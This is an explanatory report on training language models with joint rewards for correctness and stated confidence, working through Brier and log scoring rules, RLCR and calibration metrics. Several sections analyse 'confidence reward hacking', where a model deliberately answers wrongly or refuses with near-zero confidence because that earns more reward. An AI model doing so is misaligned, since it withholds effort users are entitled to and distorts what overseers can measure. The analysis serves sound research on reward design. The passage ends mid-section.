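# Why rewarding an answer and its confidence together can favour a less accurate model, even when the confidence is truthful

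## What is a joint reward for an answer and a confidence?

A joint reward is a single number that scores both whether a language model's answer is correct and how well the model estimated its chance of being correct. Researchers use joint rewards in reinforcement learning to train models to give each answer with an honest probability that it is correct. The method combines two older ideas, reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers and the theory of scoring probability forecasts.

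### Training on correctness alone

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and is later trained by reinforcement learning. In this later stage, the model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each response a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the better-rewarded ones more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each reward with the average for all the responses to the same question, so it favours a response only if its reward is above that average (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*). Researchers call the trained model a policy, a rule that turns each question into reasoning, an answer and, where the prompt asks for one, a stated confidence.

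When a program can check the answer, the simplest reward is a fixed amount, usually 1, for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced this scheme as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

RLVR improves accuracy, but it also rewards guessing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly. The guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better, however small the chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make the same argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. One of their examples is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. Yet o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions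 wrong, while GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer, makes far fewer errors.

The RLVR reward also ignores confidence. A correct answer earns 1 whether the model was sure or guessing, and the reward for a wrong answer does not depend on confidence either. The training therefore does nothing to correct an overconfident model, and there is evidence that it makes overconfidence worse. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on correctness alone, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

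Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that next-word prediction tends to keep a model's probabilities realistic because it trains the model to match the frequencies in its data. Reinforcement learning instead keeps moving probability towards whatever earned a little more reward than average, until the model is close to certain of it. Their explanation applies only indirectly to stated confidence, because they measure confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to words rather than asking it to write down a number.

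The strongest models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. The accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its stated confidence in the audit's clean condition, but the model was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Because these figures come from finished models, they cannot show which part of training produced the gap between confidence and accuracy. The before-and-after comparison with Qwen3-8B is better evidence of that.

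### Stated confidence, truthful confidence and calibration

The stated confidence q is the number between 0 and 1 that a model gives as the chance that its answer is right. The truthful confidence p is the probability that the answer is right, given the information available to the model when it states q. A model is truthful when q = p.

The words "given what the model knows" matter because a written answer is either right or wrong, so anyone holding the answer key would put the probability that it is right at 1 or 0. A predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. For their training data, they took HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed. A model that sees both paragraphs might truthfully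 state a confidence of 0.9, while the same model without them might give the same answer and truthfully state 0.2. A model that has learned very little can therefore be just as truthful as one that has learned a lot.

Researchers can't observe p directly, so they test for calibration. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. A truthful model will be calibrated over a large number of questions, but a calibrated model isn't necessarily truthful. A model that is right 60% of the time could state 0.6 on every question and be calibrated, even if it could tell which questions it had found easy.

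The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. For example, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, recorded its probability for each, and then let it try. After an audit, 87 conjectures remained, of which the model had resolved 9.

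| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share resolved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.513, so the model's probabilities were too high by about half of the whole scale. (These were forecasts made before the attempt. In the training methods at issue here, the model states its confidence after answering, but the arithmetic is the same.)

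ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that ECE depends on where one draws the bins. ECE also does not measure whether right answers get higher confidences than wrong ones. For that, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra reached 0.714 on the conjectures, so its confidences were of some use for deciding which conjectures to try first, even though they were useless as probabilities.

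### Scoring rules that make honesty the best report

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in a 1950 article in a meteorology journal. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the modern definition, in which a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

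Brier's own rule is strictly proper, and a few lines of algebra show why. Let c be the outcome, with c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one. The Brier penalty is the squared gap (q − c)². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, stating 0.5 gives 0.25, and stating 1 gives 0.30. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were the plain gap between q and c, stating 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 1 would give only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggerated confidence.

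The second term, p(1 − p), is the penalty for uncertainty, which applies even to a truthful model. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Someone who picks at random among four options and truthfully states a confidence of 0.25 receives a penalty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 on average. That should be easy to beat, but five of the 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested had a higher average penalty.

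The other rule this report uses is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. It is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. Like the Brier penalty, the log score is strictly proper, but it has no lower bound, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. A wrong answer scores about −4.6 at confidence 0.99, about −13.8 at 0.999999, and minus infinity at exactly 1.

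The best report for any given p is the same under both rules, but the rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such differences between proper rules can persist even with unlimited data, and they conclude that the choice of rule has to suit the purpose.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues put the pieces together in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it and then states a confidence. One reward trains the whole response:

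reward = c − (q − c)².

The first term is the RLVR reward and the second is the Brier penalty. At the extremes of confidence there are four possible payoffs.

| | Stated confidence 1 | Stated confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | 0 |

At confidence 1, a wrong answer now loses as much as a right answer gains. In the right-hand column, a model that states confidence 0 scores 0 whether its answer is right or wrong, because the penalty for giving a correct answer zero confidence cancels the reward for being correct. At confidence 0.7, a right answer scores 0.91 and a wrong one scores −0.49.

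The credit for correctness does not depend on q, so when it is added to the Brier penalty, the best report is still q = p. In the main HotpotQA experiment, the method cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for RLVR.

Nothing forces the two terms to count equally. The calibration weight k sets how much the confidence term counts when a correct answer earns 1:

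reward = c − k(q − c)².

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this family alongside a version that adds k times the log score to c. With the Brier penalty, k = 0 gives RLVR and k = 1 gives RLCR as Damani and colleagues define it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses the name RLCR more broadly, for correctness combined with any proper scoring rule.

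One more piece of notation makes these rewards easy to compare. Let V(p) be the expected joint reward of an answer that is right with probability p when the model truthfully states p. The model earns p on average for correctness and pays k times the unavoidable part of the Brier penalty, so

V(p) = p − k·p(1 − p).

Under RLVR, V(p) = p. Under RLCR, V(p) simplifies to p², so an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 10% chance has 0.01. If the log score replaces the Brier penalty, V(p) = p + k[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

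### Choosing the answer as well as the report

Once a model has given an answer, a proper scoring rule maximises its expected score when it reports its true confidence, but the rule doesn't guarantee which answer the model will give. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect the rain, a language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then has to forecast, and some answers are much easier to forecast than others.

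A model that answers every question with nonsense and states a confidence of 0 is always wrong, but its confidence is truthful. Its calibration error and Brier penalty are both zero, even though its answers are useless.

Damani and colleagues produced this model in practice. They took a model that RLVR had already brought to 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and trained it further on the Brier penalty alone, with no reward for correctness. Its accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero. The model had learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which maximizes that reward.

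The correctness term is meant to prevent this. Tan and colleagues distinguish two properties that a joint reward should have. The first is proper scoring, which means that a truthful report of confidence earns the highest expected reward. The second, which they call best effort, means that the expected reward for a truthful report rises with the chance that the answer is right, so the model has a reason to give its best answer. A reward can have the first property without the second, depending on k and the scoring rule.

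Damani and colleagues prove that, under RLCR, the best report for any given answer is q = p, and that among truthfully reported answers, the one most likely to be right earns the most. Their theorem compares candidate answers by their probabilities of success, but training has to choose between whole policies, each of which answers thousands of questions, some with near certainty and some with hardly any idea. A news article from their university, MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, presents the theorem as proof that such rewards guarantee models that are both accurate and well calibrated, which is a broader claim than the theorem makes.

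The accuracy of a truthful policy is the average of p over all the questions, and its expected reward is the average of V(p). Under RLVR these are the same number, so the more accurate policy always earns the higher expected reward. Once k is above zero, they are different averages, and a less accurate policy could in principle earn a higher expected reward than a more accurate one, even when both are truthful about their confidence.

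## When does a deliberately wrong answer earn more than an honest attempt?

A model can guarantee a wrong answer to almost any question by writing nonsense, or by declining to answer if the automatic check counts a refusal as an error. It can then truthfully state a confidence of 0. This response earns exactly 0 under the Brier penalty alone, under correctness minus any multiple of the Brier penalty, and under correctness plus the log score. An honest attempt earns V(p) on average, so the deliberately wrong response earns more whenever V(p) is negative.

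Tan and colleagues call it confidence reward hacking when a model deliberately answers wrongly or refuses, with low confidence, because this earns more than an honest attempt. This can happen without the model planning it, because training makes refusals on hard questions more common if they happen to earn more than attempts.

### Working out V(p) for three rewards

With the Brier penalty alone, a truthful model earns nothing for being right and still pays the penalty for uncertainty, so

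V(p) = −p(1 − p).

This average reward is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average, and one with a 99% chance still earns about −0.01. An answer the model knows is wrong therefore earns more than any answer it is unsure of, and the same as one that is certain to be right. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that trained models on calibration alone carry this risk, particularly for larger models.

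For correctness minus k times the Brier penalty, the earlier formula was V(p) = p − kp(1 − p). Its slope, the rate at which V changes as p rises, is 1 − k + 2kp. At k = 1 the slope is 2p, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. At k = 2 the slope is 4p − 1, which is negative for any p below 0.25.

If the log score replaces the Brier penalty and k = 1, then V(p) = p − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The entropy is zero when the model is certain and about 0.693 when p = 0.5.

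| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | Correctness minus 2 × Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.225 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.311 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.193 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.073 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.089 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.575 |
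| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 2, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer. If the attempt is right, it earns 1 − 2 × 0.7² = 0.02, because the penalty for stating low confidence cancels almost all of the credit. If it is wrong, it earns −2 × 0.3² = −0.18. The average is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

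The curve for k = 2 reaches its lowest point, −0.125, at p = 0.25, but a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt until p reaches 0.5. Between those two values, a model that gets better at a question raises its reward, but not enough to make an honest attempt worthwhile. For example, improving its chances from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the reward from −0.12 to −0.08, which is still less than the 0 it would earn with a deliberately wrong answer.

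Tan and colleagues classify the k = 2 reward as "non-hackable" for confidences between 0.25 and 1, because V rises throughout that range. Yet an attempt with a confidence of 0.3 earns less than a refusal with a confidence near 0. The classification doesn't cover this case because it only compares answers with confidences inside the range.

For any k above 1, a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt when p is below 1 − 1/k, and the expected reward for an honest attempt is lowest at half that value. The threshold is about 0.09 at k = 1.1, 0.75 at k = 4 and 0.9 at k = 10. A developer who raises k, the calibration weight, to get better confidences therefore also raises the chance of success needed to make a question worth attempting.

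The log score is harsher than the Brier penalty at k = 2. With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt when p is below about 0.648, so even an attempt that is more likely right than wrong can earn less. An honest attempt earns the least, −0.313, at p = 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

These thresholds allow more hacking on some kinds of question than on others. On a true/false question, a model can always do at least as well as a coin flip, so its best attempt has a p of at least 0.5 and refusing never earns more at k = 2. Under the log score, refusing still earns more if p is between 0.5 and 0.648. Open-ended questions, such as those asking for a date or the solution to an equation, allow much more hacking because a model that doesn't know the answer may have almost no chance of guessing it.

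### What this does to the ranking of policies

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of another 60. If it makes an honest attempt at all 100, its expected accuracy is 54%. If it attempts only the 40 easy questions and refuses the other 60, its expected accuracy is 36%, although both policies are truthful.

| Reward | Attempts everything (54% accurate) | Refuses the hard questions (36% accurate) |
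|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone (RLVR) | 0.540 | 0.360 |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 0.378 | 0.324 |
| Correctness minus 2 × Brier | 0.216 | 0.288 |
| Correctness plus log score | 0.043 | 0.230 |

Under the last two rewards, the policy that gives up on more than half of the questions earns the higher reward. The hacking is limited to harder questions, because an honest attempt still earns more on the easy ones. Tan and colleagues observed this pattern in trained models and point out that it can be hard to notice. A model's overall accuracy may rise during training if it gets better at the questions it attempts, even as it learns to abandon the others.

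### The gap between a right and a wrong answer

The three curves are cases of a general rule. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. An answer that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q).

Assume the reward is proper, so the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. Let V(p) be this maximum expected reward.

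When p rises slightly, V changes for two reasons. The model collects f a little more often and g a little less often, which changes V at the rate f(p) − g(p). The truthful report also moves, which changes V at the rate p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p), where the primes stand for slopes. But q = p was already the best report, and at the top of a smooth curve a tiny step sideways makes no difference to the height, so this second rate is zero. What remains is

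slope of V at p = f(p) − g(p).

For the weighted Brier reward, f(p) − g(p) = 1 − k(1 − p)² + kp² = 1 − k + 2kp. For correctness plus the log score, the difference is 1 + ln p − ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 1/(1 + e).

So V never falls if and only if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence. At k = 2, a wrong answer earns more when confidence is low. With a stated confidence of 0.1, a right answer earns −0.62 and a wrong one earns −0.02, so a model that has stated 0.1 earns more by being wrong. At 0.25, where V is lowest, both earn −0.125.

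The result doesn't depend on smooth curves. For a fixed q, the average reward p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q) is a straight line in p, running from g(q) at p = 0 to f(q) at p = 1. Since the best report for each p is p itself, V is the upper edge of all these lines, and the line for q touches it at p = q. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this picture for proper scoring rules in general, with the two payoffs given by the tangent's heights at p = 0 and p = 1. Under RLCR, for example, V(p) = p², and the tangent at 0.7 has height 0.49 and slope 1.4. It reaches 0.91 at p = 1 and −0.49 at p = 0, which are RLCR's rewards for a right and a wrong answer at confidence 0.7. *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2026) gives the same relation as f = V + (1 − p)V′ and g = V − pV′, so f − g = V′. Where V has a corner, V′ is the slope of a line that touches the curve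 there without crossing it.

### Why it is enough to check confidences near zero

Checking every confidence turns out to be unnecessary. Take two probabilities p and q, with p smaller than q. Because the reward is proper, a model whose true chance is p can't gain by stating q, and a model whose true chance is q can't gain by stating p. Writing these two facts as inequalities, adding them and collecting terms leaves

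(q − p) × {[f(q) − g(q)] − [f(p) − g(p)]} ≥ 0.

Since q − p is positive, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers never shrinks as confidence rises. So if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to 0, it does so at every confidence.

Under a proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, a standard result that Pruss also uses. The lowest reward for a right answer and the highest reward for a wrong answer therefore both occur at the lowest confidence. So V never falls exactly when every right answer earns at least as much as every wrong answer, whatever the confidence given with each.

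A growing gap also means that V bends upwards, so if a model earns more by trying a little less on a question, it earns still more by not trying at all. Tan and colleagues explain hacking with a model that mixes gibberish into its answers until its success rate has fallen to a level that earns more. At k = 2, a model with a 30% chance of being right could answer seriously half of the time, write gibberish the other half, and state 0.15 throughout. It would average −0.105 instead of −0.12. But the model presumably knows when it has written gibberish, and if it stated 0 on those occasions and 0.3 on the others, it would average −0.06. Writing gibberish every time would earn 0. With any proper reward, if V(p) is lower than V at some smaller probability above zero, then V(0) is higher than both, because a curve that bends upwards can't rise and then fall.

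### How much credit correctness needs

Damani and colleagues raised the worry about deliberate errors themselves when they introduced RLCR, and their Theorem 1 answers it for the Brier penalty at k = 1. The theorem rests on a more general result, Lemma 2, about rewards of the form

reward = b·c − S(q, c),

where b is the bonus for being right and S is a penalty based on a proper scoring rule. The lemma states that a truthful answer with a higher chance of being right never earns less, for all possible chances, if and only if

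S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ b for every p.

This is the condition f ≥ g in another form, since here f = b − S(p, 1) and g = −S(p, 0). (The last line of the printed proof omits b and reverses the signs. The slope should be b − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0), and the lemma itself is correct.)

For k times the Brier penalty, the left side is k(1 − p)² − kp² = k(1 − 2p). This is largest at p = 0, where it equals k, so the bonus must be at least k. With a bonus of 1, the largest safe weight is k = 1, which is the weight RLCR uses.

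Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions using a search tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, they note that at k = 1 the lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one, and suggest that this may make learning sensitive to the mix of training data. The concern is reasonable for hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the expected reward under RLVR, but only 0.0003 under RLCR at k = 1. At k = 1/3, the weight they tried, it adds about 0.007. So a model trained at k = 1 never earns more by being wrong, but it earns very little for a small improvement on questions it almost always gets wrong.

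Bonuses for correctness are much older than language models. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, studied exams in which students state how probable they think an answer is. If the possible answers are printed on the test, a proper scoring rule is enough to make honest reporting the best strategy. If students have to supply the answers themselves, the rule needs what they called "a certain minor modification", which Tan and colleagues describe as a constant reward for including the correct answer. Without that reward, a student could write an obviously wrong answer and score well by being certain that it is wrong. The reward removes the incentive to do this.

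No bonus of this kind is large enough to fix the log score for every p. For the log score, the left side is ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so it eventually exceeds any b. This is the second half of Damani and colleagues' Corollary 1. The first half is that some finite bonus is large enough if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is bounded.

A larger bonus for correctness can still make the failure very small. With a bonus of 1, a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt whose chance of success is below 64.8%. That threshold falls to about 1.8% with a bonus of 5, and to about 1 in 8,000 with a bonus of 10. Multiplying the bonus by 10 has the same effect on the ranking as cutting the calibration weight to a tenth, and Tan and colleagues judge hacking unlikely in practice at weights below 0.1. However, honest confidence then counts for much less relative to correctness.

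Damani and colleagues state their guarantee for bounded scoring rules, but a joint reward can also be safe with an unbounded one. The log score has two infinite penalties, one for a wrong answer at confidence 1 and one for a right answer at confidence 0. Only the second makes deliberate errors worthwhile, and Tan and colleagues give an example of a reward that has only the first. At confidence q, a right answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). The reward for a wrong answer has no lower limit as confidence approaches 1, but a right answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence, because the difference is −ln(1 − q). An honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right earns about 0.05 on average under this reward and −0.31 under correctness plus the log score, while a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 earns 0 under both.

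### All the rewards that pass the test

Tan and colleagues let the credit for correctness vary with the stated confidence instead of using a fixed bonus. Their two-part Theorem 1 covers rewards in which f and g change smoothly, and describes every one that is proper and meets their "best effort" condition, which is that V never falls.

For the reward to be proper, as stated confidence rises past q, the reward for a right answer, f, must rise and the reward for a wrong answer, g, must fall in the ratio (1 − q) to q. At q = 0.7, the model gains 3 units if it is right for every 7 it loses if it is wrong. These amounts balance for an answer with exactly a 70% chance of being right, so the model has no reason to change its report. A separate check requires f to be at least as large as g as q approaches 0. If f and g are also never flat, honesty is the only best report and V always rises. RLVR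 passes only the weaker version, which allows flat rewards, because its rewards don't change with confidence.

These rewards can be understood more concretely as quizzes. In Kalai and colleagues' proposed scheme, a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold stated in the quiz. Someone with a chance p of being right has an expected score of (p − t)/(1 − t) from answering, so answering is better than abstaining when p is above t.

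Now suppose the model gives its answer and confidence before anyone has chosen the threshold. The answer counts if the threshold is below the stated confidence, and otherwise it is scored as an abstention. RLCR is equivalent to this quiz if the threshold t has probability density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely than high ones. At a stated confidence of 0.7, the threshold falls below 0.7 with probability 0.91, so a right answer earns 0.91 on average. A wrong answer loses 0.49 on average. Both averages match the RLCR formula.

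This form makes it clear why deliberate errors don't increase the reward under RLCR. At each threshold, a truthful model that is more likely to be right does at least as well as one that is less likely, so the same holds when we average over thresholds. Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth, proper reward that never favours a worse answer has this structure. It is a weighted collection of quizzes plus fixed rewards for right and wrong answers, with the fixed reward for a right answer at least as large as that for a wrong one.

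Doubling the calibration weight breaks the last requirement. A little algebra shows that

c − 2(q − c)² = 2[c − (q − c)²] − c,

so the reward at k = 2 is twice the RLCR reward minus a fine of 1 for every right answer. A truthful model collects 2p² from the doubled reward and pays p in fines, and below p = 0.5 the fines are larger.

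## Can a less accurate policy still win when wrong answers never pay?

With a calibration weight of at most 1, V(p) never falls as p rises, so a model can't increase its reward by deliberately making an answer worse. A less accurate policy can still get a higher reward than a more accurate one, even when both are truthful, because the joint reward also depends on how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. This follows from the definitions alone.

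### Two truthful policies

Since V(p) = p² under RLCR, a truthful policy's expected reward is the average of p² over all its questions. The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. Here the average of p is the accuracy, a, and the variance of p is the spread of confidence, so

expected reward = a² + spread of confidence.

The spread is zero when a model is equally sure of every answer, and high when it is nearly certain of some answers and expects others to be wrong.

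Suppose policy A has a 60% chance of being right on every question. It can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so it truthfully states 0.6 each time. Policy B is 95% sure of half its answers and 15% sure of the rest, and it is right in those proportions. A's accuracy is 0.60 and its expected reward is 0.6² = 0.36. B's accuracy is (0.95 + 0.15)/2 = 0.55, and its expected reward is (0.9025 + 0.0225)/2 = 0.4625. B gets five more questions in every hundred wrong and still earns more. (Whether B is also the worse model for its users is a separate question.)

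With calibration weight k, the expected reward is a − k·a(1 − a) + k × spread. That gives 0.60 − 0.24k for A and 0.55 − 0.0875k for B, so B earns more when k is above about 0.33. At k = 1/3, the weight that Xuan and colleagues tried, B is ahead by less than 0.001.

### Why every reward for honest confidence has this effect

A less accurate policy can win under any strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score. Compare a policy that is always 60% confident with one that is 90% confident in half its answers and 30% confident in the rest. Both have an accuracy of 0.60. If the second policy stated 0.6 every time, it would get the same average reward as the first, because it would make the same reports and be right equally often. Under a strictly proper rule, it gets a higher average reward by stating 0.9 and 0.3 where they are true. The policy with the larger spread of confidence therefore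 gets more reward at equal accuracy, and can still get more when it is slightly less accurate.

The argument works for any two confidences and any mixture of them, so V is strictly convex, meaning that a straight line joining two points on its curve lies above the curve between them. Tan and colleagues note this property in an appendix, for rewards that strictly increase with confidence when the answer is right and strictly decrease with confidence when it is wrong.

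So for every k above 0, some less accurate truthful policy scores higher than a more accurate one. How much accuracy can be lost depends on k. In the comparison of 0.6 with 0.9 and 0.3, the spread is 0.09, which adds 0.09k to the reward. At k = 0.01, this addition is equivalent to less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

No reward can rank all truthful policies by accuracy and also give strictly more for honest confidence than for false confidence. To rank them by accuracy, V would have to be a straight line, since any upward bend lets a wider spread of confidences make up for lower accuracy. As the previous section showed, each stated confidence q has its own line, which touches V at p = q and never rises above it. If V is straight, a line that touches it somewhere between 0 and 1 without crossing it must be the same line. The reward for a right answer is then the same at every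 stated confidence between 0 and 1, and so is the reward for a wrong answer. Such a reward ignores confidence, as RLVR does.

All the rewards from the previous section except RLVR show the effect. They include the one Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

| Reward | Policy A (60% accurate) | Policy B (55% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
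| Correctness alone (RLVR) | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 0.360 | 0.463 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.233 | 0.406 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.073 | 0.239 |

RLCR and the hybrid never reward a deliberately wrong answer, yet they put B first.

### How much accuracy can a policy give up?

With the Brier penalty there is a simple limit. A truthful policy's expected reward is its accuracy minus k times the average of p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is never below 0 or above 1/4, the reward is never higher than the accuracy and never more than k/4 below it. If B earns at least as much as A, then

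accuracy of B ≥ reward of B ≥ reward of A ≥ accuracy of A − k/4.

B can therefore be at most k/4 less accurate than A. That is 25 percentage points at k = 1, about 8 at k = 1/3 and 2.5 at k = 0.1.

The largest losses in accuracy occur when the favoured policy states a confidence of 1 whenever it is right and 0 whenever it is wrong. This policy incurs no confidence penalty, so its expected reward equals its accuracy. Under RLCR, a policy that is right 70% of the time and states a confidence of 0.7 for every answer has an expected reward of 0.7² = 0.49, so the first policy beats it with any accuracy above 0.49. If the constant-confidence policy is right 50% of the time, the first policy needs an accuracy only slightly above 0.25 to win, and the loss approaches its maximum of 25 percentage points.

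The limit assumes that both policies are truthful. If the policy with 70% accuracy were overconfident and always stated a confidence of 1, it would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a policy with perfect self-knowledge could earn more despite being 29 percentage points less accurate.

The largest possible accuracy loss between truthful policies depends on the reward. For the Brier-log hybrid, it is 1/e, or about 37 percentage points. A constant-confidence policy with an accuracy of 0.63 earns about 0.26 under that reward. A policy with perfect self-knowledge again earns its accuracy, so it wins with any accuracy above that. Removing the incentive for deliberate errors therefore doesn't make this second effect small.

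### Murphy's split of the Brier penalty

Forecasters have long separated these ingredients. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the average Brier penalty into three parts, a method whose history and generalisations Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, describes:

average Brier penalty = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between a stated confidence and the success rate at that confidence, so lower is better, despite the name. It is zero for a truthful policy. Resolution measures how much the success rate varies between confidence levels. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that under the Brier penalty, resolution is the variance of those success rates. For a truthful policy, this equals the variance of its stated confidence. Uncertainty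 is a(1 − a), the penalty for always stating the overall success rate, a.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty | −0.24 | −0.2475 |
| Resolution | 0 | +0.16 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Expected RLCR reward | 0.36 | 0.4625 |

B is slightly worse than A on accuracy and uncertainty. Its whole advantage comes from resolution.

Rewarding resolution is uncontroversial in weather forecasting, where forecasters are scored on the same events. If it rains on 30% of days, the uncertainty term is 0.21 for every forecaster. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, a 2021 paper on sports forecasts, describes this term as the part of the variance that is out of the forecaster's control. The same holds when language models judge statements written by others. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*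 (2026), for example, the test set is balanced, so the uncertainty term is 0.25 for every model. When the outcomes are fixed, a forecaster can raise resolution only by learning more about the same events. Bröcker proves that the better-informed of two truthful forecasters then never gets a worse expected score under any proper scoring rule.

A language model that rates its own answers chooses the answers whose correctness it forecasts, so changing how it answers can change both its success rate and its resolution. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) therefore treats the uncertainty term as comparable only within one model and one dataset. Policies A and B give different answers, so B's resolution doesn't prove that B is better than A at forecasting the same events. B improves its score by giving answers whose correctness is easier to predict.

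Two of the models that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics are a mild example of this pair. Plain RLCR reached an accuracy of 72.7% with an average Brier penalty of 0.17, for a reward of about 0.56. Another version, which first trained on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty, reached 72.2% with a penalty of 0.14, for a reward of about 0.58. Their calibration errors were similar, at 0.10 and 0.08, but they differed more in AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It was 0.67 for plain RLCR and 0.78 for the other version. Half a point of accuracy could easily be chance, and the models differed because of the extra training, not the reward. But the joint reward ranks the slightly less accurate model first. It would also rank that model above one that was right 75% of the time and gave every answer 75% confidence, which would earn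 0.5625.

### Why the RLCR theorem doesn't rule this out

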